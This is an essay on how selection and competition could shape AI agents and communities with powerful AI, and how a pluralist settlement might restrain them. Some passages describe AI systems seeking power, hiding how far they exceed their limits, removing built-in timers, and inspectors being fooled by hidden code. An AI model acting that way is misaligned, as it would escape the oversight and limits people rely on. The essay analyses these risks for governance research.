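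Accuracy also rose in the version with random replacement, though not significantly, which suggests that rewriting a prompt may tend to make it more thorough even without selection. The collapse in accuracy happened despite any such tendency. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute both changes in accuracy and the fall in token use to selection, but not the rise in token use among agents fined for errors.

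Both sides of the PNAS exchange could cite this experiment. The team wrote the payment rules and a program did the copying, so the agents were not feral. Yet the breeding changed a trait that nobody had selected for, as Müller and colleagues feared. The harm might be smaller in real markets, where customers who check the answers would stop paying for wrong ones. The experiment also used one model and one task, and only the prompts evolved.

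Selection among AI agents need not make them worse partners. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a study by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents could donate to one another and the more successful half survived each generation. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those based on GPT-4o. The study did not include a comparison run without selection, so biased rewriting could explain part of the difference.

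### Three routes to a human–AI individual

Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that if people and AI become increasingly dependent on each other, selection might one day act on the combination as a unit. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey describes three routes by which this might or might not happen.

On the first route, developers retrain a powerful AI and it keeps what it has learned, but it does not reproduce. It could still affect human evolution by shaping how people communicate and make decisions. Rainey compares it to an ecological scaffold, like the reeds that divide bacteria into separate mats. At the extreme, institutions might let people have children only in association with a particular AI system. Selection would then come close to acting on the person and the AI as a pair, but the pair would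 not reproduce, so he places this route largely outside full Darwinian individuality.

On the second route, AI systems reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own, then form partnerships with people. This would be an egalitarian transition. Rainey expects that, as in other such transitions, the partners' interests may diverge, and keeping them aligned may require sanctions or the freedom to choose another partner. This route requires self-replicating AI, which both sides of the PNAS exchange want to prevent.

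In the third route, parents would pass their AI systems to their children, along with what those systems had learned from the parents. The AI would not have to replicate itself or be carried in an egg or sperm. A reliable social rule would be enough, such as one giving every child an AI system derived from those its parents used. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, and if the AI affected how many children people had, selection could act on the combination. In 2023, Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable" because the ingredients already exist.

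The conditions may be easy to set up, but selection under them would be slow, since each round would take a human generation. It could also be weak. If one company sent every family the same update, that update would erase most of the inherited differences between their AI systems. People who changed supplier as adults would break the line of descent.

If a composite of people and AI became an individual, people might not control it. When two microbes formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection on the composite would favour whichever arrangement left more descendants.

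This warns about what evolution permits without estimating how likely it is. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg find it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, and that they want people to keep their ability to act for themselves by steering it. According to a press release on Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship between humans and AI.

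Companies could become composites sooner than families because they could reproduce without waiting for a child to grow up. They vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce, since much of what makes one successful is in the habits and knowledge of its staff. Rainey imagines a company that encodes its routines, knowledge, training and decisions in a portable AI system. Someone could then copy the system to another place, where it would recruit new people and create a company much like the first. Competition would favour the companies that produced the most faithful descendants, and those companies would tend to keep employees who complied with the AI.

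### What counts as reproduction for a community

A community is harder to copy than a company, and several processes can look like its reproduction. Founding a colony comes closest. Colonies of Hutterites, a Christian group that farms communally in North America, typically divide once they have well over a hundred members. The daughter colony keeps the parent's beliefs and common ownership of property, and both colonies can divide again.

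Growth differs from reproduction, since a city that doubles in size is still one city. Conversion is usually growth too, because it moves people between existing communities. It counts as reproduction only when the converts organise a new community modelled on the old one.

Imitation spreads traits between communities without creating new communities. In the late nineteenth century, Japan modelled its navy largely on Britain's and its army largely on Prussia's, but it was not the offspring of either country. A community that takes its laws from one neighbour and its AI systems from another has no single parent, so it cannot easily belong to a line of descent. In such cases, it is the law or the AI system that reproduces.

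By this standard, most present-day communities form a weak Darwinian population at best. AI could change that by making colonies easier to found and more like their parents. A community could give each daughter community an almost exact copy of its laws, its records and the AI systems that apply them. If AI systems did most of the work, the parent would need few people willing to leave. The daughters would pass on their small differences to their own colonies, and communities whose values led them to found the most colonies would become more common, which is the "locust" problem in a fully Darwinian form.

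### How growth alone can erode values

Values can lose ground even when no community attacks another, founds a colony or changes its values. Suppose that two communities each control half the world's resources. One spends 20 per cent of its income on art and on care for the weak, and its resources grow by 2 per cent a year. The other spends nothing on either, and its resources grow by 3 per cent a year. The first community's share of the world's resources then shrinks every year.

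| | Start | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower community's share of resources | 50% | 27% | 5% |
| Share of world income spent on art and care | 10% | 5.5% | 1% |

In the Price equation, this change belongs entirely to the first sum, which measures changes in each community's share of the total. The second sum is zero because neither community changed internally. The equation requires shares to change but does not require anything to have offspring.

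Some theorists would call this Darwinian evolution. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* defines such evolution as a change in the distribution of variation caused by interactions with the environment that affect fitness. Under this definition, units that never reproduce can evolve, which the paper supports with simulations. The two communities do not meet the definition of a Darwinian population used for bodies and beehives. The choice of definition does not affect what happens to art and care.

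Whether communities reproduce with inherited variation does affect how far the process can go. Growth alone changes only the relative sizes of existing communities, so the world cannot become more ruthless than its most ruthless community was at the start. Reproduction with inherited variation keeps producing new types, some of which may expand faster than any before them. Existing communities can also become new types by changing internally. For example, if the slower community cut its spending on care to keep up, the second sum would also turn negative.

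A community whose share of resources falls can still be better off. After 100 years, the slower community in the example has about seven times the resources it began with and spends seven times as much on art and care. It is in danger only if the faster community can use its larger share to overpower it, or if both need something in fixed supply, such as land. A limit on copying would not remove that danger, because neither community has copied anything.

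## How a pluralist settlement could use these mechanisms

Because growth alone can erode values, a settlement would have to limit how far the fastest-growing communities could outgrow the rest, as well as prevent conquest. Bodies, beehives and genomes suggest ways to do this, but communities with powerful AI could copy their systems, hide what they were doing or pull ahead much faster than cells, bees or genes can.

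### The pressure to expand

In "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith describes parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith expects human work to become hopelessly uncompetitive once AI can do nearly everything better, but human values could still direct the AI that replaces it. He asks whether those values would then be able to compete with other values.

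The hardest rivals to compete with are Carlsmith's "locusts", which value only expansion and so never stop to use what they take. But a community could also fall behind much less ruthless rivals because it refuses to lie, spends resources on protecting fragile human bodies, or pauses to think about whether its plans are right. When an audience member pointed out that no locusts exist yet and that the first would be only half-locusts, Carlsmith replied that the pressure would work in the same way by degrees. If he is right, a ban on locusts would have to draw a line on a continuum. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, however, argues that competition can also sustain values.

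Carlsmith's remedy is to stop such values from arising or becoming too powerful, which could mean enforced limits on reproduction, space colonisation or military build-up. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children to stop them overthrowing him. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such prevention.

Assadi gives a danger or a precedent for each of his three ways to avoid an evolutionary future:

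- A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that almost nobody wants. It could also become a tyranny, with no freer country left for its subjects to compare it with.
- Strong coordination could let many parties keep to agreed limits without a common ruler, as countries did when they phased out the CFC gases that were damaging the ozone layer.
- A strong advantage for defence can come from isolation. Some Andaman Islanders went on hunting and gathering partly because farming peoples could not reach them until ships improved.

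A pluralist settlement relies mainly on coordination, but it needs some of a government's power to enforce its rules. Assadi admits that the boundary is unclear. For example, he cannot say whether the United States was one state or many under its first constitution, from 1781 to 1789.

He assumes that an evolutionary future would be inevitable if none of the three existed, so its probability is at least the chance that all three are absent. Someone who thought each had a 50 per cent chance of existing if the others did not would have to accept a probability of at least 12.5 per cent. They would need to be nearly 80 per cent confident of each to lower that minimum below 1 per cent.

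Assadi, citing Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, also notes that the largest units of organisation have grown over the history of life, as they have in human history. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and no organism has included all of life since life's beginning, even though the trend might suggest that a world government comes next.

### Three rules for unequal growth

Suppose two communities start with equal resources, and one grows by 2 per cent a year and the other by 1.5 per cent. After 500 years, the faster community holds 1.02⁵⁰⁰/(1.02⁵⁰⁰ + 1.015⁵⁰⁰) of the total, or about 92 per cent. The table compares this outcome with the outcomes under three simple rules. Resources are shown as multiples of each community's starting amount.

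| Rule | Faster community | Slower community | Faster community's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 1,700 | 92% |
| Cap: nobody may grow by more than 1.5% a year | 1,700 | 1,700 | 50% |
| Fixed shares: each year, the two pool everything and divide it equally | 5,900 | 5,900 | 50% |
| Tax on expansion: each year, the larger pays the smaller 2% of what it holds above half the total | 7,500 | 5,900 | 56% |

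A cap preserves the balance only if it is no higher than the slower community's growth rate. With a cap of 1.75 per cent, the faster community would still reach 92 per cent of the total, but after about 1,000 years instead of 500. A strict cap also wastes most of the possible growth, because the faster community ends with less than a tenth of what it could have had and the slower one gains only safety.

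Fixed shares leave both communities much richer than the cap does if the faster one keeps growing at the same rate. It might slow down, because it would keep only half of whatever it added, or a hundredth in a settlement of 100 communities. This problem does not arise in Frank's model, where members put effort into competing but never into producing. Fixed shares are therefore safer for things that no community makes, such as land, sunlight or unclaimed stars.

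The tax lets the faster community stay ahead but eventually stops the gap from widening. Payments rise as the gap grows until they cancel the advantage of faster growth, at a share of 56 per cent. The faster community loses less under the tax than under the other two rules, but it still ends with little more than a third of what it could have had, so it would need a reason to keep paying. Shared fate, policing and fair allocation could each provide one. Hardly anyone has applied the biology to such a settlement, so the biological parallels that follow are this reference's own inferences unless an author is named.

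### Shared fate: joint infrastructure and the exit option

The complex cell is a better model for a settlement than the single-cell bottleneck, because its partners did not have to be alike. Communities could build joint infrastructure that made leaving as hard as it is for a mitochondrion. Seven of them might share a chip factory, for example, and divide the control codes so that it ran only if at least five agreed. A community that attacked the others would lose its supply of chips.

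Mutual stakes could help stop a community from taking more than its share, which dependence alone would not do. Suppose that a raid would raise one community's income by 10 units and lower another's by 30. If each owned a quarter of the other's income, the raider would keep only 7.5 of the 10 units and would lose 7.5 through its stake in the victim, so it would gain nothing. With larger stakes, the raider would lose income.

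The stakes have the same effect as relatedness in Frank's model, but a raider could stop paying, whereas a worker bee cannot cancel her relatedness to her sisters. AI might make this harder if the communities jointly controlled the systems that collected and paid out the income. Wealth might also make raids less tempting. Assadi reports Ben Garfinkel's argument that although richer neighbours are more worth robbing, people become satisfied quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal. This depends on human psychology, as Assadi notes, so it would not apply to a locust, which would never be satisfied.

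AI could also weaken shared fate by making communities self-sufficient. People depend on distant strangers partly because nobody can learn every trade. A community that could copy skilled AI workers might soon make its own chips, medicines and weapons, reversing the ratchet that keeps parts inside a biological collective. Sudden growth would have a similar effect, because a community that held almost all of the world economy would have little reason to care what happened to the rest. Assadi estimates that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 to about 15 per cent of the world economy, and imagines a future acceleration that takes one country from 15 to 95 per cent.

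Settling far away is the most direct way for a community to escape a shared fate. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes how independent groups might send waves of colonists in different directions until coordination among all of them became permanently impossible. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk adds that a race to launch the first probes would disadvantage communities that wanted time to reflect. A community could therefore damage the pluralist settlement by leaving early, even without attacking anyone.

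Distance could also protect communities. Assadi mentions that the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies beyond one another's reach, though only after tens of billions of years. Until then, a settlement would struggle to govern its colonies from a centre. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so an inspector on Earth would wait over eight years for the answer to a question. Bodies avoid such delays because each cell carries its own copy of tumour suppressor genes such as *TP53*. Colonists could likewise carry the settlement's rules in AI systems that the other communities had checked before departure.

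A ban on all departures would trap people in bad communities. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) revisits the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a utopia made up of many different communities, which is a kind of pluralist settlement. Ramsahoye fears that one expansionist culture might take over all the others, but also that communities might defend themselves by sealing their borders so tightly that nobody could leave. A settlement would have to let people leave their communities but still hold every community to the common rules.

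### Policing: inspection, sanctions and limits on copying

Mutual inspection could serve the same purpose among communities as worker policing does in a hive, but it might reveal too much. For example, Assadi says the United States might have trouble proving that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, because the evidence could make them easier to destroy. He suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day help. A community might use one to prove that it was running fewer AI systems than the limit without showing what they were doing.

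Rivals might also build an inspector together. Assadi discusses a proposal by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman for "treaty bots", robots that the parties to an agreement design jointly to enforce it. Each party would have to trust that the others had hidden nothing in the design. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious code in harmless-looking software, suggests how difficult it could be to establish that trust. In the 2015 contest's scenario, two countries were dismantling nuclear weapons and used a detector to check that each object was a real warhead. The winning program changed how much data the detector analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its weapons.

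Forgeries could deceive inspectors, much as the Cape honeybee's eggs may deceive the workers in other hives. AI could improve both inspection and forgery, and Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that inspectors will have the advantage. He is also unconvinced that advanced AI systems will be able to prove their intentions to one another by sharing their code. If they resemble today's systems, their code may be as hard to interpret as a brain.

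Sanctions can make up for imperfect inspection. Jon Hovi and colleagues, whose work Assadi describes, proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should pay large deposits in advance and lose them if they broke it. Suppose that breaking a rule would bring a community 10 units. If it had deposited 100, it would lose on average by cheating once the chance of getting caught exceeded 10 per cent. Egg-eating among bees has to be far more reliable, because it takes away only what the cheater would have gained. But someone has to hold the deposits, and the threat of losing one would hardly deter a community strong enough to seize it back.

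The speed of copying may be harder to deal with than concealment. If a community's 1,000 AI systems doubled every day, it would have about a million after 10 days and a trillion after 30, so monthly inspections would be useless. But the copies would need computers to run on, so inspectors could count chips, which take far longer to make than copies of software.

Limits could also be built into the AI itself. In the 2025 talk *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes AI systems that each look after one place or community and have no wider goals. Tang calls them *kami*, after the local spirits of Shinto. Each would have a resource cap, a timer that ends its work, a pact against expansion and a duty to seek new democratic approval before taking on more. Tang warns that without such limits these systems could gradually extend their reach.

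Large rodents limit their cells in a similar way, by shutting down telomerase. But many cancer cells switch this enzyme back on, and a community could likewise remove its AI's timer, so inspectors would have to keep checking that the limits still worked.

Some dangers would have to be prevented every time. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that could destroy everything it reached. If a small group could ever trigger it, the settlement would need effective policing everywhere. Honeybee colonies are no precedent for this, because they can tolerate the few eggs that escape policing, each of which does little harm.

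A settlement would also have to fund its policing. Rather than leave this to its strongest members, as in Frank's later model, it could charge communities in proportion to their resources to pay for a common inspectorate. In the growth example, however, an unrestrained faster community would eventually pay 92 per cent of the budget and could paralyse the inspectorate by withholding its money. Limits on growth would need enforcement, but they would also protect it by keeping any one community from providing so much of the funding.

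The inspectorate's power is as hard to settle as its budget. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help from any it finds trying to build weapons, but it has no force of its own. Assadi thinks that global bodies able to enforce their decisions directly would be a world government. A settlement could try to avoid this by giving its inspectors authority over very few matters, but inspectors strong enough to stop a conquest might be able to extend that authority themselves.

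### Fair allocation: lotteries and early agreements

Lotteries sometimes work much like fair meiosis. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing and disputes in the 1970s. They limited licences and divided the water into numbered places, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a place by lot, then moved one place along every day. The fishers monitored and enforced the arrangement themselves.

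In Alanya, the lottery decided only where each fisher started, and the daily rotation gave everyone a turn at the good fishing spots. Genes also get repeated chances, because meiosis draws again for every egg or sperm. A single lottery for distant galaxies would be much riskier, because a community that drew badly might never get another chance. Dividing each region of space among all the communities would be closer to the fishers' rotation.

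Two countries might instead divide resources according to their strength. If they agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they could give it 60 per cent of what they are disputing and avoid the destruction. But Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, points out that the favoured country becomes stronger once it controls its 60 per cent, and nothing stops it from demanding more.

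In meiosis, a gene that gets into one egg has no better odds of getting into the next. To copy this feature, communities would have to prevent whoever receives a large share of resources in one division from gaining an advantage in the next. They might, for instance, set the same military limits for every community, even where wealth was unequal.

Communities might accept equal shares more readily before they know which of them will become strongest. Suppose ten communities could either fight over 100 units, with the winner taking everything, or accept 10 units each. A locust values every unit equally, so if its chance of winning is 10 per cent, it expects 10 units either way and has no reason to prefer peace. Most people, however, value extra wealth less as they become richer. If a community's satisfaction is the square root of its resources, an equal share gives it a satisfaction of about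 3.2. An even contest gives it a 10 per cent chance of a satisfaction of 10, which is an expected satisfaction of 1.

The same community would refuse equal shares if it learned that its chance of winning was 40 per cent, because the contest would then be worth 4. It would start to refuse once its chance rose above about 32 per cent. Good forecasts, which powerful AI might produce, could therefore make agreement harder. A community that had made a secret breakthrough might also learn of its advantage before the others did, and delay the talks until it could use the breakthrough. These are reasons to agree on the rules early, while forecasts are poor and no community is far ahead.

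AI could make such an agreement easier to keep. Communities could build AI systems to apply the formula for dividing resources, and use cryptography to run a lottery whose fairness everyone could check. Meiosis both makes the random draw and carries out the result, but communities would still need someone to stop a community that lost the lottery from taking what it wanted.

### Whether interdependence would hold

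Tang's local AI systems would be safe only if they stayed local. In October 2025, Tang and an AI safety specialist who writes as plex discussed whether they would. The specialist had criticised Tang's talk online, arguing that powerful systems tend to become consequentialists, which choose whatever actions best achieve their long-term aims. Controlling more resources would help with almost any aim, so plex expects such systems to seek power even if their designers never intended it.

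Tang replied by comparing ordinary symbiosis with symbiogenesis. In ordinary symbiosis, the partners remain separate, and Tang expects that one would eventually take over. In symbiogenesis, they merge into a new organism, as the ancestor of the mitochondrion did with its host. Tang thinks this deeper cooperation might be more stable. The mitochondrion keeps some agency inside the larger cell, and people might similarly keep some inside larger systems that include AI.

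plex expects competition to remove the people. An AI system that ignored human input would make decisions more efficiently than one that waited for it, and would gradually win. A rule that protected people might not help much. If every powerful AI had to look after 100,000 conscious humans, plex predicted, each would do so as cheaply as possible.

The biology partly supports both Tang and plex. Mitochondria have lasted inside other cells, but only while their hosts needed something from them. In 2016, Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla, had lost all its mitochondria. It gets its energy another way, and genes acquired from bacteria have taken over another essential mitochondrial function. Tang's analogy therefore depends on whether AI systems would go on needing something that only people could provide, and plex thinks they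 would not.

Even a lasting merger would not be a pluralist settlement, because the partners would lose their independence. Tang's wider proposal would preserve more independence, because the local AI systems would form a federation and leave each problem to the most local level that could solve it. plex worried that local decisions could each look sensible while the whole system developed something like a cancer. Tang answered that the people affected would also have to reason about problems at each higher level, as in Ostrom's layered institutions.

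They also disagreed about incentives. Tang thought that AI with firm limits could offer better economic returns, and that building any other kind might become as unacceptable as making Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. plex thought that AI without limits would earn more, and that countries gave up Freon because good replacements were available. Tang replied that the replacements were not ready on a large scale when governments agreed to the phase-out, and that the deadline forced companies to develop them. This is a good answer about Freon, but it doesn't address plex's broader point, which was that plex knew of no technology with anything like AI's economic and strategic importance that the world had held back.

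The dispute over enforcement matters most for a settlement. Tang suggested that if enough large players followed the rules, they could contain a few that did not. plex saw a continuum from AI that stays within limits to AI that pursues its aims without any. plex argued that each step towards the second brings an advantage, and that how far an AI has gone is much easier to hide than to detect. If so, no single step would look like a clear violation, and the enforcers might act too late.

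Another reader doubted that limited AI could compete. Tang conceded that this doubt is justified wherever attack is stronger than defence, and so argued for developing technologies that strengthen defence. This brings Tang close to Assadi's third way of avoiding an evolutionary future. By the end of their conversation, Tang and plex both wanted a stable system at the top that would prevent the worst outcomes and leave people free to flourish beneath it. plex still thought this would need a much better theory of how to keep AI aligned with human values as it became more capable, but endorsed Tang's work on coordination as a way to gain time or find a solution.

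### How long AI could keep the rules in place

A community might cooperate for decades and then decide to stop. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make institutions far more durable than any in history. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Governments have fallen because leaders died, supporters rebelled or foreigners invaded. AGI systems would not age, and they could replace human officials and soldiers and keep copies of themselves in many places.

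They also describe how rivals could use such systems to bind themselves. Communities with different values could jointly design an AI that represented a compromise between them, then give it enough military power to enforce that compromise. If this worked, it would solve the commitment problem that Assadi describes. Such an AI could enforce a narrow rule, such as a ban on certain weapons, and leave everything else to the communities.

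Keeping the AI's values the same for so long would take several precautions. Error-correcting codes can preserve the stored data almost perfectly, but an AI that learns about the world might still change its aims. Its designers could restore it to an earlier, tested state at any time. They could also put each important question to many copies with slightly different experiences, then follow the majority's answer. If each of three copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of a wrong answer, the majority would be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time.

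Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could give up economic growth and new technology to do so. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years. These claims are about what is feasible, not what people will choose. They also assume that researchers learn to give AI the intended goals, a problem nobody had solved when they wrote.

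Such durability would also require a great deal of power. Finnveden and colleagues have in mind an institution with no serious military or economic rival, perhaps because most of the world's powers had agreed to set it up. To stay secure, it might have to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or leaving to colonise space. A settlement protected by such an institution would have many communities but only one serious military power.

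The guardian could still allow some changes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every kind of change except those its founders had endorsed, such as changes that result from democratic votes or moral reflection. The founders might also make the institution durable in stages, planning for a few decades at first and extending the arrangement as they became more certain of what they wanted. This would give them time to discover mistakes.

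Restoring an AI to an earlier state resembles the single-cell bottleneck, because both remove changes that have built up since the last fresh start. Neither can remove a flaw that was there at the beginning. An animal that inherits a damaged tumour suppressor gene has the damage in every cell, and a flaw in the original guardian would return each time someone restored it. A majority vote among copies would not help, since they would all have the same flaw. Bodies with serious inherited flaws tend to leave fewer offspring, but a single worldwide guardian would have no competitors to replace it.

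## Where the analogy fails

Unlike bodies, hives and genomes, a worldwide settlement would have no competitors, and the same is true of a single guardian. This weakens the comparison. Other differences concern what communities can do that cells cannot, and what people would lose if the settlement resembled a body or a hive too closely.

### No rival settlements

Selection among bodies gave large animals their defences against cancer, but nothing similar would favour good rules over bad ones in a single settlement. This objection rests on the principle that an adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine it. Wilson calls this Williams' Rule, after the biologist George Williams.

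Biologists have long argued about the same problem over Gaia, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis's hypothesis that life on Earth keeps the planet habitable by regulating its environment. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) restates Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould's objection that Gaia cannot have evolved by natural selection, because there is only one Gaia and it has no offspring.

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) apply similar reasoning to human institutions in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*. They estimate that humanity lacks the group structure needed for global environmental rules to evolve. They also expect rules for managing a resource to lag behind the power to exploit it. For example, a society can pass air-quality laws for a continent only once it has grown to that size.

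One reply is that people can design what selection could not produce. According to a text reproduced on MindBlog (2023), a planet without rivals can still improve if people make its welfare their goal, try variations and copy the practices that work. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* also treats deliberate institutional reform as a way to control the instability that human culture has caused in the global ecosystem.

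Design can sometimes replace trial and error altogether. Brian Tomasik's essay on Darwinism, on the site Reducing Suffering, gives the example of finding the highest value of 2 + x − x². Evolution would have to try many values of x and keep the best. A mathematician can set the slope, 1 − 2x, to zero and find at once that x is 0.5. But nobody has an equation for how communities with powerful AI would behave, so their designers would still need trials. They would also have to agree on a goal. Communities with different values might agree to prevent conquest but disagree about what planetary welfare is.

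Smaller federations could provide the trials. Suppose ten federations tested a set of rules for 50 years each. The chance that all ten survived would be 59 per cent if the rules had a 10 per cent chance of failing in any century, and 95 per cent if they had a 1 per cent chance. Trials could expose rules that fail often, but not rules that fail once in 10,000 years. Outsiders may also give a federation's members a reason to stay together, which a worldwide settlement would lack.

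*Darwinizing Gaia* (Doolittle 2025) defends a third reply, that selection can act through persistence alone. Suppose 1,000 planets each have one settlement. Half the settlements have good rules and a 1 per cent chance of collapse per century, and half have poor rules and a 10 per cent chance. After 20 centuries, about 409 settlements with good rules and 61 with poor rules would remain. The share with good rules would have risen from 50 to 87 per cent, although no settlement had reproduced.

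Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that selection by persistence would be natural selection, but only because there are many planets. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. All the children in a class may be good at music because each had years of training, or because the school admitted only children who passed a music exam. The exam explains who is in the class, but it did not make any child more musical. Persistence likewise changes which settlements remain, but it does not improve any of them.

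With a single settlement, it would also be hard to tell good rules from luck. In the example, about one in eight of the poor settlements lasts 20 centuries. Hermida and Okasha compare the problem to explaining why a slightly biased coin landed heads on its only toss. Long survival would still be some evidence that the rules were good, but people would have to choose the rules before they had that evidence.

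A lone system may contain competing parts. *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* (Boyle, Moody and colleagues, 2025) models such competition in the cycles through which living things and their surroundings exchange chemicals. Communities in a settlement could likewise try different local rules. But Waring and colleagues think selection among groups smaller than the whole world would probably work against whatever helps the whole to persist. They consider it highly unlikely that selection for the whole's persistence would outweigh selection among the smaller groups, because those groups change so quickly.

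A system can also go through several trials in a row, which *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) calls sequential selection. After each collapse, the system reorganises until it reaches another stable state, which need not be better than the last. Later attempts may do better if something carries over from earlier ones, such as a greater variety of organisms or, in a settlement, written records of what went wrong. This requires that another attempt be possible after a failure, and a community that had conquered all the others would have no reason to allow one.

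People could improve a settlement through design, small trials and recovery from failure. But these methods depend on people noticing faults and having the power to correct them, whereas natural selection among animals removed faults that no animal understood.

### The missing failures

The collectives that biologists can study are mostly those that lasted. Multicellular life arose at least sixteen times, but nobody knows how often cells began to form groups that later fell apart, because soft-bodied clumps of cells rarely leave fossils. The success rate would be 80 per cent if there were 20 beginnings in all, but less than one in a thousand if there were 20,000.

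The problem goes back to the last universal common ancestor, from which every known organism descends. Doolittle argues that this ancestor must have had competitors because it was already a fairly sophisticated cell. None of those competitors has known living descendants.

Observers will also always find themselves among the successes. *Selection Principles for Gaia* points out that observers can evolve only on a planet that stays habitable, so they would see a stable biosphere even if such planets were extremely rare. Similarly, people would not be here to study the evolution of bodies if every attempt had failed.

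The appearance of ever larger wholes over the history of life also does not prove that they tend to form. Okasha notes that the earliest life had the lowest possible level of complexity, so random change alone would have produced some more complex forms. He adds that an observed trend cannot settle the question, because a believer in the tendency can attribute exceptions to constraints, and a sceptic can attribute increases to circumstances.

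Experiments avoid part of this difficulty because researchers can count the failures, as Hammerschmidt and colleagues did with their lines of bacteria. They show what happens with and without a mechanism, however rarely it arises in nature. Human history also preserves some failures, including those Ostrom studied.

The biological cases can help identify what a settlement would need, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely one would be to succeed. The four famous transitions are all successes, and counting only them leaves out any attempts that failed.

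### Foresight

Unlike cells and genes, communities can plan, bargain and agree to change the rules. They could therefore accept fixed shares or pay deposits to gain a later benefit, and act on a danger before it harms anyone.

The same abilities let communities undo what they have agreed. Suppose that ten communities share 100 units equally and that any six can vote to change the division. Six could take everything and have 16.7 units each instead of 10. The four left with nothing could then offer 20 units each to two members of that majority and keep 15 each. All six in the new coalition would gain, so the division would change again. Some majority could always do better by replacing the current division.

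If every change to the settlement needed unanimous consent, no coalition could take the others' shares, but any one community could block the correction of a serious flaw. This trade-off has no counterpart in meiosis. A driving gene may benefit its neighbours on the chromosome, but genes have no procedure for agreeing to abolish fair meiosis.

Communities can also hide their intentions, whereas a plasmid either responds to the shared inhibitor or doesn't, and selection acts on the result. A community could obey every rule for decades while preparing to break them all at once. Policing based on observed behaviour would not detect this until it was too late.

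Foresight may protect generous values from competition if, as Christiano assumes, people who hold them can copy their rivals' strategies. Christiano also claims that selection would then favour patience rather than selfishness. Tomasik discusses this claim in an essay on the Reducing Suffering website. He finds it plausible that some far-sighted altruism would survive, but he expects it to remain a minority value. States and corporations can plan too, and selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would have as much reason to be patient as altruists.

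Even if the argument is right, altruists who must keep up with ruthless rivals have to postpone the help they want to give, perhaps for as long as the rivalry lasts. A settlement would be valuable to them because it would let them help sooner.

### Values that spread sideways

A cell inherits its genes from its parent cell and normally cannot swap them for a neighbour's, but people adopt values from friends, teachers, strangers and, increasingly, AI systems. Members of a community may therefore resemble one another without being bound together as kin are.

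Frank's measure of relatedness does not require common descent, so shared values could in principle replace shared genes. But persuasion can change values quickly. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other cooperated, which gave a relatedness of 0.36. If 5 per cent of each group adopted the behaviour of a random member of the other group each year, the difference between the groups would shrink by a tenth annually. Relatedness would fall below 0.2, the level required for cooperation in that example, within three years, and to about 0.04 within ten.

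Persuasion can also raise relatedness. If half the minority in each group instead conformed to the majority, the groups would become 90 and 10 per cent cooperators, and relatedness would rise to 0.64. If such differences lasted, selection among cultural groups could act on them. *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017), by David Sloan Wilson, suggests that selection at several levels may be the only feasible explanation of human cultural evolution.

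This reply shows that shared values can restrain competition, but they do so less thoroughly than kinship. The cells of a young embryo share nearly all their genes, so a gene affecting any kind of competition is likely to be in all of them. Two people may share a religion and still be rivals for money, office or land. Doolittle describes a similar limit in ecosystems, whose members arrive from many places. An ecosystem has "too many parents" to resemble any one of them overall, so heredity works at best one trait at a time.

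Because beliefs can spread sideways between communities, a settlement also faces a problem that bodies do not. It would forbid one community to conquer another, but a community could still absorb its neighbours by converting their members. If it used AI systems far better at persuasion than any person, the result might be hard to distinguish from conquest. Banning persuasion, however, would trap people in the beliefs they were born into. The settlement would have to separate fair argument from manipulation, and the biological cases do not show how to do that.

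### Members that matter in themselves

About a fifth of the cells in a slime mould die to make its stalk. Few people would call this a tragedy, because cells show no sign that they can suffer or want anything for themselves. The members of a settlement would be people, and perhaps AI systems, whose lives matter whether or not they benefit the whole.

Nejad Kourki lists Plato, Thomas Hobbes, Herbert Spencer and Émile Durkheim among those who compared societies to organisms. But Spencer argued that the two differ morally, because consciousness is concentrated in one part of an animal, while every member of a society has it. He concluded that a society exists for the benefit of its members, not the reverse.

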